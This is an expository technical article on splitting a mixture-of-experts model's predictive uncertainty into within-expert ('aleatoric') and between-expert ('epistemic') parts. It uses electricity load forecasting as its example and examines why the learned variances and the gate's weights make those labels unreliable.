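# Expert disagreement and per-expert variance as measures of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in mixture-of-experts models

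## Mixtures of experts and the two kinds of uncertainty

A mixture of experts is a machine-learning model that combines several sub-models, called experts, which are usually neural networks. Another component, the gate, gives each expert a weight for each input, and the model's prediction is the weighted sum of the experts' predictions. In some mixtures, each expert predicts a variance as well as a value. These mixtures provide two measures of uncertainty: the variances the experts predict and how much their predicted values differ. Many researchers interpret the first as a measure of noise in the data and the second as a measure of what the model has not learned. This interpretation is much less secure than the arithmetic behind it, which is simple and exact.

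### What a mixture computes

Take a model that forecasts electricity load, the total demand on a grid, one day ahead. Its input $x$ holds recent load, the weather forecast, the hour and the day of the week. Expert $i$ returns a forecast $\mu_i(x)$, the gate returns a weight $w_i(x)$, and the combined forecast is

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,\mu_i(x),\qquad w_i(x)\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i(x)=1.$$

The gate, or router, usually computes one score $s_i(x)$ per expert and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, $w_i=e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Suppose three experts forecast 40, 42 and 47 gigawatts (GW), and the gate gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the combined forecast is about 41.1 GW.

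This is dense gating, in which every expert runs and has some weight. A sparse gate keeps only the $k$ highest scores, gives the other experts zero weight and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. With $k=2$, the weights in the example become 0.73 and 0.27, and the forecast falls to 40.5 GW. The third expert never runs, so its 47 GW forecast does not affect the output. Sparse gating is used to save computation, as Sun, Kudrat and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Analysis*. It also tends to send nearly all inputs to a few experts, which designers counter by adding random noise to the scores or a penalty for uneven use. A gate's weights therefore reflect some engineering compromise as well as how well each expert suits the input.

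Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues proposed the design in 1991, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, because a single network learns several subtasks slowly, as progress on one disturbs the others. They tested it on telling apart four vowels, with 50 speakers for training and another 25 for testing. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts reached the target error after about 1,100 passes through the data, while ordinary single networks needed 2,200 to 2,400. All of them reached 90% accuracy on the test speakers. In every run, all but two or three experts in the mixture finished with weights of practically zero, and the rest divided the vowels among themselves, each concentrating on one confusable pair. These experts differed because training rewarded a division of labour. They also supplied only a mean. Jacobs and colleagues noted that the input could set each expert's spread too, but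 they had not yet tried it.

The name has since come to cover two different things. In a model-level mixture, the 1991 kind, each expert is a complete model that produces a full prediction. In a layer-level mixture, the experts are components inside a larger network. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, where expert layers replace the ordinary feed-forward blocks. Very large models use this arrangement with sparse gating. Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates only 104 billion at a time (*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, 2026). For each token (a word or piece of a word), its router picks 16 of 896 experts, and two more "shared" experts run on every token (*GC-MoE K3*,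 2026). The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

The difference matters for measuring uncertainty. In a model-level load forecaster, the experts' predictions differ in gigawatts and can be compared with the next day's actual load. A layer-level expert outputs a vector of internal numbers that later layers transform further, so there is no observation to compare it with. *MoGU* (Aviv, Goldberger and Shavit, 2026) considers only mixtures of complete models, partly because their uncertainty bears more directly on decisions.

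If every expert returns the same number whatever the input, a fixed average of the experts is also constant. But if the gate varies the weights with the input, a mixture with enough constant experts can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. He and colleagues start from this result and prove that it still holds under sparse gating with a fixed $k$. For example, one expert might always forecast 25 GW and another 45 GW, with a gate that shifts weight from the first to the second as the day warms up. The combined forecast could be excellent even though the experts differ by 20 GW every hour of the year.

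### Noise and ignorance

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome that remains however much data of the same kind one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) give roughly these definitions in their review, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, but note that what counts as irreducible depends on the chosen class of models.

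When a model forecasts electricity load for an ordinary week in October, its uncertainty is mostly aleatoric. The training data contains many such weeks, so the model has already learned how demand rises in the morning and falls at night. The remaining uncertainty comes from many people's private decisions about when to use ovens, heaters and machines, and another ten Octobers of data would barely reduce it.

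A heatwave beyond anything in the record is different. Britain had a severe one in June 2026. Temperatures peaked at a record 37.7°C, requests for home air conditioning more than quadrupled, and the grid operator issued its first ever summertime notice asking the market for extra capacity, as Young (2026), in *Extreme heat puts pressure on the electricity system*, reports. A model whose training data contain no comparable heat has little basis for predicting how steeply demand climbs. There is a fact of the matter, and a few such heatwaves in the record would go a long way towards revealing it. Forecasters do meet this situation in practice. The Texas data in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) run to 70,128 hourly readings from 2018 to 2025, and the heat dome of August 2024 falls in the period set aside for testing, after the training data end.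 (The heatwave has its own noise too, of course. The two kinds of uncertainty are usually both present, in different proportions.)

Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart is useful because they call for different remedies. If a wide forecast reflects ignorance, the operator can buy data, run trials with large customers or improve the model. If it reflects noise, none of this helps much, and it makes more sense to hold more reserve capacity or delay the commitment until closer to the hour. In the short run the operator needs reserve against both, since a shortfall is just as bad whatever its cause, so the amount to hold tonight depends on the total width of the forecast. The split matters mainly for deciding what to do before the next heatwave.

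"More data" also needs some care. Haußmann and colleagues list four sources of epistemic uncertainty, and a longer record directly addresses only one of them:

- Training variability: the same data and the same design give different models, depending on the random start and the order of training.
- Data variability: a finite record leaves the best-fitting model uncertain. This is the part that shrinks as the record grows.
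- Misspecification: no model in the chosen class matches reality, so the error persists even with unlimited data.
- Domain shift: the model faces conditions that its training data do not represent.

The heatwave belongs mainly under the last heading. Ten more years of data from mild Junes would barely reduce the uncertainty about it. Haußmann and colleagues add that whether reported uncertainty rises under such a shift depends on the method, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use it as a warning.

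### Forecasts with a spread

A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to all the possible outcomes for an input. The simplest version is a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$ the network computes from the input. The variance must depend on the input because some hours are noisier than others. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (de Vilmarest, 2026) lets the error variance for French national load depend on explanatory variables, and finds that the dispersion among several weather forecasts helps to predict the extremes.

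Nobody observes a variance directly, so training has to infer it from misses. The usual loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood,

$$\mathcal L(y;\mu,\sigma^2)=\tfrac12\left(\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

which leaves out a constant. In words, it is a measure of how improbable the actual outcome $y$ was under the forecast. The first term charges the model for a wide distribution, and the second charges it for a miss, with a smaller charge the wider the distribution was. Say the forecast was 40 GW and the load turned out to be 42. With a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 GW the loss is 2.0; with 2 GW it is about 1.2; with 4 GW it climbs back to 1.5. The best $\sigma$ for a single case equals the size of the miss. Over many similar cases the best $\sigma^2$ is the average squared miss, which is how a network can learn a noise level that no data set contains as a label.

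One network trained this way still represents a single view of how load depends on weather. Bayesian statistics represents ignorance by keeping many candidate models in play. It starts from a prior, a weighting of the candidates before any data, and multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that it gave to the observed data $\mathcal D$. After rescaling, the result is the posterior over models, $p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)$, where $\theta$ stands for one candidate's parameters. The predictive distribution then averages over all of them:

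$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\,d\theta .$$

In this formula, the spread of $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ for a fixed candidate is aleatoric uncertainty, and the variation between candidates is epistemic. For example, two candidates might agree up to 30°C, above which one adds 0.5 GW per degree and the other adds 1 GW. They differ by 0.5 GW at 31°C and by almost 4 GW at 37.7°C, but we cannot tell them apart from a record with few days hotter than 31°C.

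The exact posterior of a large neural network is impractical to compute. A common substitute is the deep ensemble, which trains several complete models independently on the same data from different random initializations and averages their predictions with equal weight. Plentiful data constrain the members to similar predictions, but their predictions can diverge in regions without data, so their spread roughly approximates the spread of the posterior. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts ensembles with mixtures, in which a gate weights the experts separately for each input. In the paper's own mixture for labelling street scenes, one expert was trained on urban images and the other on motorway images, so the experts did not share training data as ensemble members do.

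The standard check on a probabilistic forecast is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 90% of a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the outcome. Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*, tested a load forecaster that represents uncertainty about its own weights. During heatwaves, its 90% intervals contained 89.6% of outcomes, against 64.7% for a conventional recurrent network. They attribute the difference to epistemic uncertainty. That may be right, but their model also had a separate recalibration step after training, and it is impossible to tell from the coverage figures alone how much each contributed.

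Good coverage can be misleading because it is an average. If one hour in ten is hot, a forecaster can cover 50% of the hot hours and 94% of the others and still report about 90% overall. Coverage also tests only the total variance, so two forecasters can issue identical intervals and get identical scores even if one attributes all its variance to noise and the other attributes it all to ignorance.

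### The proposal

Suppose each expert in the mixture supplies a mean and a variance. On an October Tuesday, three experts might forecast 34.8, 35.0 and 35.3 GW, each with a standard deviation of 1 GW. In the heatwave they forecast 39, 44 and 50 GW, again with a standard deviation of 1 GW each. The October forecast may be uncertain because demand is noisy, and the heatwave forecast because the model has not learned enough about such conditions. The mixture's total variance is exactly the sum of two parts that would correspond to these explanations. The first is the gate-weighted average of the experts' variances, and the second is the gate-weighted variance of their means, which measures expert disagreement.

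Choi and colleagues made the same division some years ago in a mixture density network, a single network that outputs all the weights, means and variances, and used it to tell missing data from heavy noise, according to the short history in *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (2025). Aviv and colleagues state the proposal for mixtures of experts most plainly: the within-expert part "can be viewed as the *aleatoric uncertainty*", and the spread of the means is the epistemic part. They also compared both parts with forecast errors on four data sets from electricity transformers, using two expert designs. The aleatoric part had the higher linear correlation with error in seven of the eight comparisons, though its correlation was never above 0.31, while that of the epistemic part ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. These results are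 some evidence that the two measures are useful, but little evidence that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are right, since noise and ignorance both produce errors.

*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) goes further and offers a proof, under the heading "Disagreement is epistemic". It uses a language model with small trainable expert modules added to its frozen layers, where disagreement among the chosen experts helps to determine how many of them to use. The algebra is sound, since the spread of the chosen experts' outputs is never negative and is zero only when they are all the same. But the word "epistemic" enters in the proof's first step, which treats the experts as an ensemble, and the whole proposal depends on that step. Members of a deep ensemble all attempt the same task, so where they differ, the data did not settle the answer. Experts in a mixture may differ for that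 reason too, or because training gave them different jobs.

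## The formula that splits a mixture's variance in two

The split follows from the law of total variance, a standard result in probability, so it holds regardless of why the experts differ.

### Deriving the split

Treat the mixture as a lottery with two draws. The first picks expert $i$ with probability $w_i$. The second draws the outcome $y$ from that expert's distribution, which has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. (All of these depend on the input $x$.) The combined forecast is $\hat y=\sum_i w_i\mu_i$, as before. If the first draw picked expert $i$, the distance between the outcome and the combined forecast has two pieces:

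$$y-\hat y=(y-\mu_i)+(\mu_i-\hat y).$$

Squaring this gives three terms. The first, $(y-\mu_i)^2$, averages to $\sigma_i^2$ by the definition of variance. The second, $(\mu_i-\hat y)^2$, is a fixed number once we know the expert. The third is the cross term $2(y-\mu_i)(\mu_i-\hat y)$, which averages to zero because $y-\mu_i$ does. Averaging what remains over the experts, with the gate's weights, gives

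$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\sum_i w_i\,\sigma_i^2}_{\text{within experts}}+\underbrace{\sum_i w_i\,(\mu_i-\hat y)^2}_{\text{between experts}}.$$

The formula holds for any expert distributions that have means and variances, Gaussian or not. But $\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)$ is the variance of the model's own predictive distribution, so the split is exact even if that distribution is far from the true one.

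For example, two experts with weights 0.6 and 0.4, means 10 and 14, and variances 4 and 1 give a combined forecast of 11.6. The within-expert term is $0.6\times4+0.4\times1=2.8$, and the between-expert term is $0.6\times1.6^2+0.4\times2.4^2=3.84$. The total variance is 6.64, so on the usual reading about 58% of the uncertainty is epistemic.

### What the gate contributes

A different gate could weight the same two experts in proportion to $1/\sigma_i^2$, as Aviv and colleagues do instead of training a separate gate. The weights would then be 0.2 and 0.8.

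| | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Within experts ("aleatoric") | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Between experts ("epistemic") | 3.84 | 2.56 |
| Total variance | 6.64 | 4.16 |

The variance attributed to noise has fallen by 43% and the variance attributed to ignorance by a third, even though neither expert has changed and nobody has collected any data.

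With two experts, the between-expert term simplifies to $w_1w_2(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2$. A gap of 4 between the means contributes 4 when the weights are equal and nothing when one expert has all the weight. A gate that strongly favours one expert therefore shrinks the measured disagreement towards zero, even when the forecasts are far apart. Sparse gating can also shrink it. In the earlier example, with forecasts of 40, 42 and 47 GW, the between-expert term is about 4.1 GW² under dense gating. The third expert has only 9% of the weight but accounts for three quarters of that term. Dropping this expert to save computation, and keeping the top two, cuts the term to 0.8 GW².

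When the weights are posterior probabilities, changing them ought to change the model's uncertainty, because they are part of what it has learned, and a candidate with a weight of 0.09 has a 9% chance of being the right one. A gate's weights can rarely be read this way, since they are trained to make the combined prediction good, often with a penalty for uneven use. The fact that the weights are learned also does little to justify a change in the within-expert term. The noise in tomorrow's load doesn't depend on the weights, so at most one of 2.8 and 1.6 can be the right estimate of it.

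### How the two terms got their names

The law of total variance holds for any way of sorting outcomes into groups. Suppose the load on a grid averages 38 GW on weekdays and 33 GW at weekends, with a variance of 4 GW² around each average. Over the whole week, the within-group variance is 4 GW² and the between-group variance is about 5.1 GW². Statisticians call the between-group variance the explained variance, because knowing the day removes it. It doesn't measure ignorance here, since the grid operator knows which day it is.

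When the formula came to neural networks, it was not interpreted in terms of noise and ignorance. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) introduced the model of that name and gave the variance formula as one of several statistics computable from its output. Bishop wanted to handle problems in which one input has several correct outputs. For instance, a robot arm can often reach the same point with its elbow up or down. In his simplest test, the data came from the equation $x=t+0.3\sin(2\pi t)$ plus a little noise, and the task was to recover $t$ from $x$. For $x$ near 0.5, three values of $t$ fit. An ordinary network trained on squared error returned roughly their average, which was a poor answer, while a mixture with three components captured all three. The components' means differ there because all three answers are right, so more data would not bring them together.

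Bishop also noted that his training loss was formally equivalent to the one Jacobs and colleagues had used for competing experts, but he called his interpretation "quite different". He wanted to model the complete distribution of the outcome, and he used the components to describe it.

The names "epistemic" and "aleatoric" for the two terms came from Bayesian work. Depeweg and colleagues (2017) helped to establish them in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, where they applied the law of total variance to a network with uncertain parameters. Each "expert" in the formula is then one possible setting of the parameters, weighted by its approximate posterior probability. They called the between-expert term epistemic because more data will typically narrow the posterior. Their network also had a random hidden input, which can shift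 the prediction from one draw to the next much as a change of parameters can. They counted the spread from this input as aleatoric because no amount of data would remove it. A spread of predictions was therefore epistemic only if it came from uncertainty about the parameters.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*, then carried the names over to Bishop's network. They were looking for a cheaper version of a method by Kendall and Gal, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off and applies the variance formula to the results. A mixture density network supplies several means in a single run, so Choi and colleagues used its components in place of the repeated runs. Their argument for keeping the names goes roughly as follows:

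1. The expected squared error of a forecast is the noise variance plus the squared error of the model's mean. These are the aleatoric and epistemic parts.
2. The mixture's total variance is the within term plus the between term.
3. The variances that a network predicts capture the noise in the data, so the within term is aleatoric.
4. The between term must then be the epistemic part.

The totals in steps 1 and 2 need not be equal, because the first is an error measured against the true function and the second is a property of the model alone. If all the components share the same wrong mean, the between term is zero no matter how large the model's error is. Choi and colleagues also tested the correspondence on synthetic data, and those tests are better evidence for it than the derivation is.

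Later authors changed the groups again but kept the names. Aviv and colleagues explicitly replaced the repeated runs with experts, and *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* does the same for a mixture that predicts how strongly drug molecules bind to proteins. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) uses a distribution over network parameters that varies with the input. In its experiments the noise variance is constant, so any change in total variance between inputs falls in the "epistemic" term by construction. If the real noise varied with the input, only that term could reflect the variation.

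### The version for classification

When the outcome is a category, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of category $c$. Entropy is zero when one category is certain. With two categories, it reaches its maximum of 0.693 at fifty-fifty. The unit is the nat, and 0.693 nats make one bit. If expert $i$ predicts the probabilities $p_i$, then

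$$\underbrace{H\Big(\sum_i w_i\,p_i\Big)}_{\text{total}}-\underbrace{\sum_i w_i\,H(p_i)}_{\text{average within experts}}=\underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

In the lottery, the mutual information $I$ is the average amount by which learning the first draw (which expert) would reduce uncertainty about the second (which outcome). It is zero only when all experts with nonzero weight make the same prediction. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the variance formula as the regression analogue of this one. The terms here are commonly interpreted in the same way, with average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

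Suppose two equally weighted experts predict whether the grid will need emergency capacity tomorrow. If one puts the probability at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 0.693 nats. Each expert's own entropy is only 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.368. If instead both experts say 0.5, the average and the total entropy are the same, but the mutual information is zero. The split is attractive because it distinguishes these two cases, which the combined forecast does not. The operator would surely want to know whether a forecast of 0.5 comes from two confident experts who contradict each other or from two who each put the probability at 0.5.

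Researchers often compute the total uncertainty and the aleatoric part, then subtract to get the epistemic part. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that Depeweg and colleagues did this. Any error in the aleatoric estimate then carries over to the epistemic estimate with the opposite sign.

### The dispute over the entropy split

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the equation but reject the interpretation of its terms as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They list properties that sensible measures of the two uncertainties should have, and argue that entropy and mutual information lack several of them.

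Their best example concerns a learner who is trying to find the probability $\theta$ of a "yes". A learner who knows nothing might treat every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The formula then attributes 0.72 bits to noise and only 0.28 to ignorance. A second learner is sure that the answer is fully determined, and gives equal weight to $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$. This learner knows more than the first, but the mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. Likewise, in a mixture of experts, experts that had learned nothing relevant could all return 0.5, and the formula would give an epistemic uncertainty of zero.

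The example is damaging if "epistemic" uncertainty means how little the learner knows about $\theta$. But if it means how much knowing $\theta$ would improve the next prediction, the numbers are right, because even perfect knowledge of $\theta$ would leave the first learner with 0.72 bits of uncertainty on average. An operator deciding whether to buy more data may well care more about the improvement in prediction.

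They also object that mutual information changes when a belief shifts without widening. It is 0.04 bits for a belief spread evenly over 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.08 bits for one spread over 0.45 to 0.85. Variance avoids this problem because it is 0.013 for both beliefs. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes using variance for classification too, one label at a time. But variance does no better than mutual information on the main example, where the learner who knows nothing gets an epistemic variance of 0.083 and the one who knows that the answer is determined gets 0.25.

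Wimmer and colleagues seem to be mistaken about one of the listed failures. They state that mutual information can fail to rise when a belief spreads out around the same mean. But entropy is concave, so such a spread lowers the average entropy and leaves the total unchanged, which means mutual information has to rise. Their example compares two beliefs with different means, 0.7 and 0.5.

Their separate objection to adding the parts together is harder to answer. Before a learner has seen any data, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale and the parts must add up to the total, the aleatoric part has to be zero, even when the process is noisy. The estimate of noise thus depends on how much the learner knows. Their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs partly support this. As the training set grew from 1% to 100% of the available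 data, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three of four cases, although the noise in the data had not changed.

Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, respond by adjusting the predictions before splitting them. Their method gives each category $c$ a factor

$$\Gamma_c=1-e^{-\bar p_c/(k_c s_c)},$$

where $\bar p_c$ is the ensemble members' average probability for that category, $s_c$ is the standard deviation of their probabilities, and $k_c$ is a setting that training can learn. The factor is close to 1 when the members agree and shrinks as they diverge. The method multiplies each member's probabilities by these factors, rescales them to sum to 1 and applies the ordinary entropy split. (Gillis and colleagues call the factor a gate, but it weights categories, not experts.) In the example with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, both categories have the same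 average and the same spread. With equal settings they get the same factor, which cancels in the rescaling, and the mutual information stays at 0.368 nats.

The factors do matter in less symmetrical cases, with mixed results. When Gillis and colleagues moved a three-member ensemble's average prediction without changing its spread, the ordinary split's epistemic value rose by 0.029, from 0.016 to 0.045. With $k=2$ it rose by only 0.006. This is an improvement on one of Wimmer and colleagues' complaints, though oddly Gillis and colleagues' own comparison table lists the ordinary split as not having that problem. In another test they kept the average fixed and spread the members apart, and with $k=2$ total uncertainty fell from 0.730 to 0.592 as disagreement increased. Gillis and colleagues present their framework mainly as a complement to existing measures that needs less computation. The framework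 also keeps the additive form, so the objection about a learner with no data still applies.

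## How experts learn a variance, and what it absorbs

The within-expert term averages the experts' predicted variances, so it can measure noise only if those variances do. Training does not ensure this, because it fits each expert's variance to the size of that expert's errors, which can come from noise in the outcome or from a wrong predicted mean.

### From network output to variance

An expert that predicts a variance usually has two output branches, or heads, on top of shared layers. One head outputs the mean $\mu$. The other outputs an unrestricted number $z$, which may be negative, so the expert has to convert it into a positive variance. Aviv and colleagues use the softplus function,

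$$\sigma^2=\ln(1+e^{z}),$$

which is close to zero for very negative $z$, equals 0.69 at $z=0$ and is almost the same as $z$ when $z$ is large. A common alternative is to treat $z$ as the logarithm of the variance, so that $\sigma^2=e^z$. *Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference* (2026) does this in a model of plasma spectra, with a separate variance for each channel because the noise spikes at the edges of the spectrum.

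Training then repeats the same four steps:

1. The expert computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ for a batch of inputs.
2. The Gaussian loss compares them with the actual outcomes.
3. The derivatives of the loss give the direction in which each output should move.
4. The optimizer changes the network's parameters slightly in that direction.

For a single case, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\sigma^2}=\frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

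The second of the two derivatives controls the variance. The step raises the variance when the squared miss is larger than the predicted variance and lowers it when the squared miss is smaller. If the forecast was 40 GW with a variance of 1, an outcome of 42 GW has a squared miss of 4 and raises the variance, while an outcome of 40.5 GW has a squared miss of 0.25 and lowers it. Neither derivative depends on why the forecast missed.

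### Why the variance includes the expert's own error

Hold the expert's mean fixed at $\mu$ for some input. Let the true average outcome be $f$, and let the outcomes be $y=f+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. The variance stops moving, on average, when it equals the expected squared miss:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{best}}=\mathbb E\big[(f-\mu+\varepsilon)^2\big]=\tau^2+(f-\mu)^2 .$$

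The cross term $2(f-\mu)\,\varepsilon$ averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. If the noise variance is 1 and the expert's predicted mean is off by 2, the best-fitting variance is 5. Four fifths of that comes from the expert's error, which a better model would remove, but all of it is usually interpreted as aleatoric.

*One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation for constant noise and extends it to noise that varies with the input. It also notes that earlier work on separating the two uncertainties mostly judged methods by prediction error, without comparing the estimated noise with the true noise. Prediction error alone would not reveal that a variance of 5 is wrong.

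In a mixture, the absorbed error has an odd consequence. Suppose each expert trains on all the outcomes for an input, so that its variance settles at the value above. Averaging over the experts with the gate's weights gives

$$\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2=\tau^2+(f-\hat y)^2+\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\hat y)^2 .$$

The within-expert term contains the noise, the squared error of the combined forecast and the between-expert term. For example, suppose the true average is 42 GW with a noise variance of 1, and two equally weighted experts forecast 40 and 44. Each is off by 2, so each learns a variance of 1 + 2² = 5. The between-expert term is 4, which brings the mixture's total variance to 9. But the combined forecast of 42 equals the true average, so its expected squared error is only 1. The total variance includes the disagreement twice, once in the experts' variances and once in the between-expert term.

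If both experts forecast 40 instead, they still learn variances of 5, but the between-expert term is zero. The within-expert term, which is supposed to measure noise, then contains all of the model's epistemic uncertainty.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this happening in a deep ensemble. They generated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth with a lot of noise on the right. On the left, the members all missed the oscillations in much the same way, so their disagreement was low and their predicted variances were far too high. Averaged over the test inputs, the gap between the predicted and the true noise fell from 0.235 with 100 training points to 0.122 with 500. More data therefore removed about half of the excess, although by definition it cannot reduce noise. The overestimate on the left persisted, though. Jiménez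 and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty. The same reasoning suggests treating a well-fitted within-expert term as an upper bound on the noise.

Zhang and colleagues propose a partial remedy. Their method assigns each training case an estimated noise value, forces these values to average zero, and fits the noise level to what remains. With a large sample, the estimate tends to $\tau^2+\operatorname{Var}(f-\mu)$, with the variance taken over the training inputs. Suppose $\tau^2=1$. If the predicted mean is 2 too low everywhere, the method removes the excess and returns 1. If the predicted mean is 2 too low on half of the inputs and 2 too high on the other half, the method removes nothing and returns 5. The second kind of error is surely more common in a trained network, because the network can correct a constant offset by changing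 a single parameter. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method still overestimates the noise.

### When the variance is too small instead

The derivation assumed a mean that does not depend on the outcomes. In practice an expert learns its mean and variance from the same data, which pushes the learned variance down. If the mean is fitted to two outcomes for the same input, it falls at their midpoint, and their squared distance from it is on average only half the true variance. Usually there is only one outcome per input, and a flexible enough network can fit it exactly, leaving an error of zero.

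*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes how the variance collapses once the misses are close to zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to the variance is then about $1/(2\sigma^2)$. It is always positive, so each step lowers the variance, and it grows as the variance shrinks, so the collapse speeds up. Aviv and colleagues set a small lower bound on the variance in their loss, which keeps the calculation stable but does not make the variance accurate.

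When a network is trained on molecular energies from a given quantum-chemical method, anything its variance head learns is model error, because the method always returns the same energy for the same arrangement of atoms and the labels therefore have no noise. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, trained ensembles of ten such networks on 50,000 low-fidelity energy calculations and then fine-tuned them on 5,000 high-fidelity ones. The correct noise estimate was zero throughout, but the networks learned variances that tracked their training errors. Both shrank during fine-tuning, until the predicted variance on unfamiliar molecules and high-energy configurations was between a tenth and a hundredth of the actual squared error. Tolloso and colleagues suggest that the variance head had learned to match the training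 errors and predicted similarly small values for new inputs where the errors were still large.

The standard remedy is to fit the variance on data that was not used to fit the mean. Jordahn and colleagues train the mean first, freeze it, and then use held-out data to fit simple linear variance heads to the network's intermediate layers. On most of their tests, this gave likelihoods at least as good as those of networks that learned the mean and variance together, and for one molecular property, 200 held-out examples were enough to beat them. On a data set of Californian house prices, however, one of the older methods did better. The jointly trained networks also needed held-out data to rescale variances that had collapsed almost to zero, although those variances were often still in the right order.

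This makes the variance a good estimate of how far the forecast will miss, but not of the noise alone, because held-out misses also include all of the expert's own error. In the earlier example, where the noise variance is 1, a variance head that overfits might output 0.1, while one properly fitted to held-out data would output 5.

### How a high variance slows the mean

The derivative for the mean also has the variance in its denominator. A forecast that is off by 2 with a variance of 5 has a derivative of 0.4. One that is off by 0.1 with a variance of 0.01 has a derivative of 10, so the forecast with the smaller error gets 25 times the correction.

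Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on a sine wave with very little noise. With squared error, the network reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, it had still not fitted part of the wave after ten million, even though the true curve minimized that loss. Early in training, the network had fitted one region better than the rest and raised the variance elsewhere to account for the larger errors. The high variance then weakened the corrections in the badly fitted region, and the imbalance grew as the fit improved in the good region.

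When the high variance reflects real noise, weak corrections help by keeping the network from fitting random outliers. But hard cases and noisy cases affect the loss in the same way. In a data set for predicting object motion, Seitzer and colleagues found that the cases the network had effectively ignored were the most important, because they contained the non-trivial physical interactions. A load forecaster could ignore the hottest hours in its record in the same way.

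Their remedy, $\beta$-NLL, multiplies the loss for each case by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor as a constant when taking derivatives. The derivative with respect to the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. With $\beta=0$ this is the original loss, and with $\beta=1$ the mean is trained as it would be with squared error. With $\beta=0.5$, which Seitzer and colleagues found was generally the best compromise, the derivatives of 0.4 and 10 become about 0.9 and 1.

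Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) take a different approach in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* and never update the mean and the variance at the same time. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* suggests simpler precautions, such as limiting the log-variance to a reasonable range. Jordahn and colleagues did not see the fault in their own experiments when they trained until the mean stopped improving on held-out data. They suspect that researchers often stop too early because they monitor the likelihood instead. Stopping early may explain many of the reported cases, but it hardly explains the sine wave, where training ran for ten million updates. The fault seems to be real, and its severity seems to depend a lot on the data and the training schedule.

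None of these changes stops the learned variance from absorbing the mean's error. Jiménez and colleagues point out that $\beta$-NLL changes how the mean evolves during training but not the target for the variance. A better mean leaves less error to absorb, so the practical benefit may still be large.

### Far from the data

The loss is computed only on training inputs. For an input far from all of them, no observed outcome constrains the variance, so it depends on how the network extrapolates.

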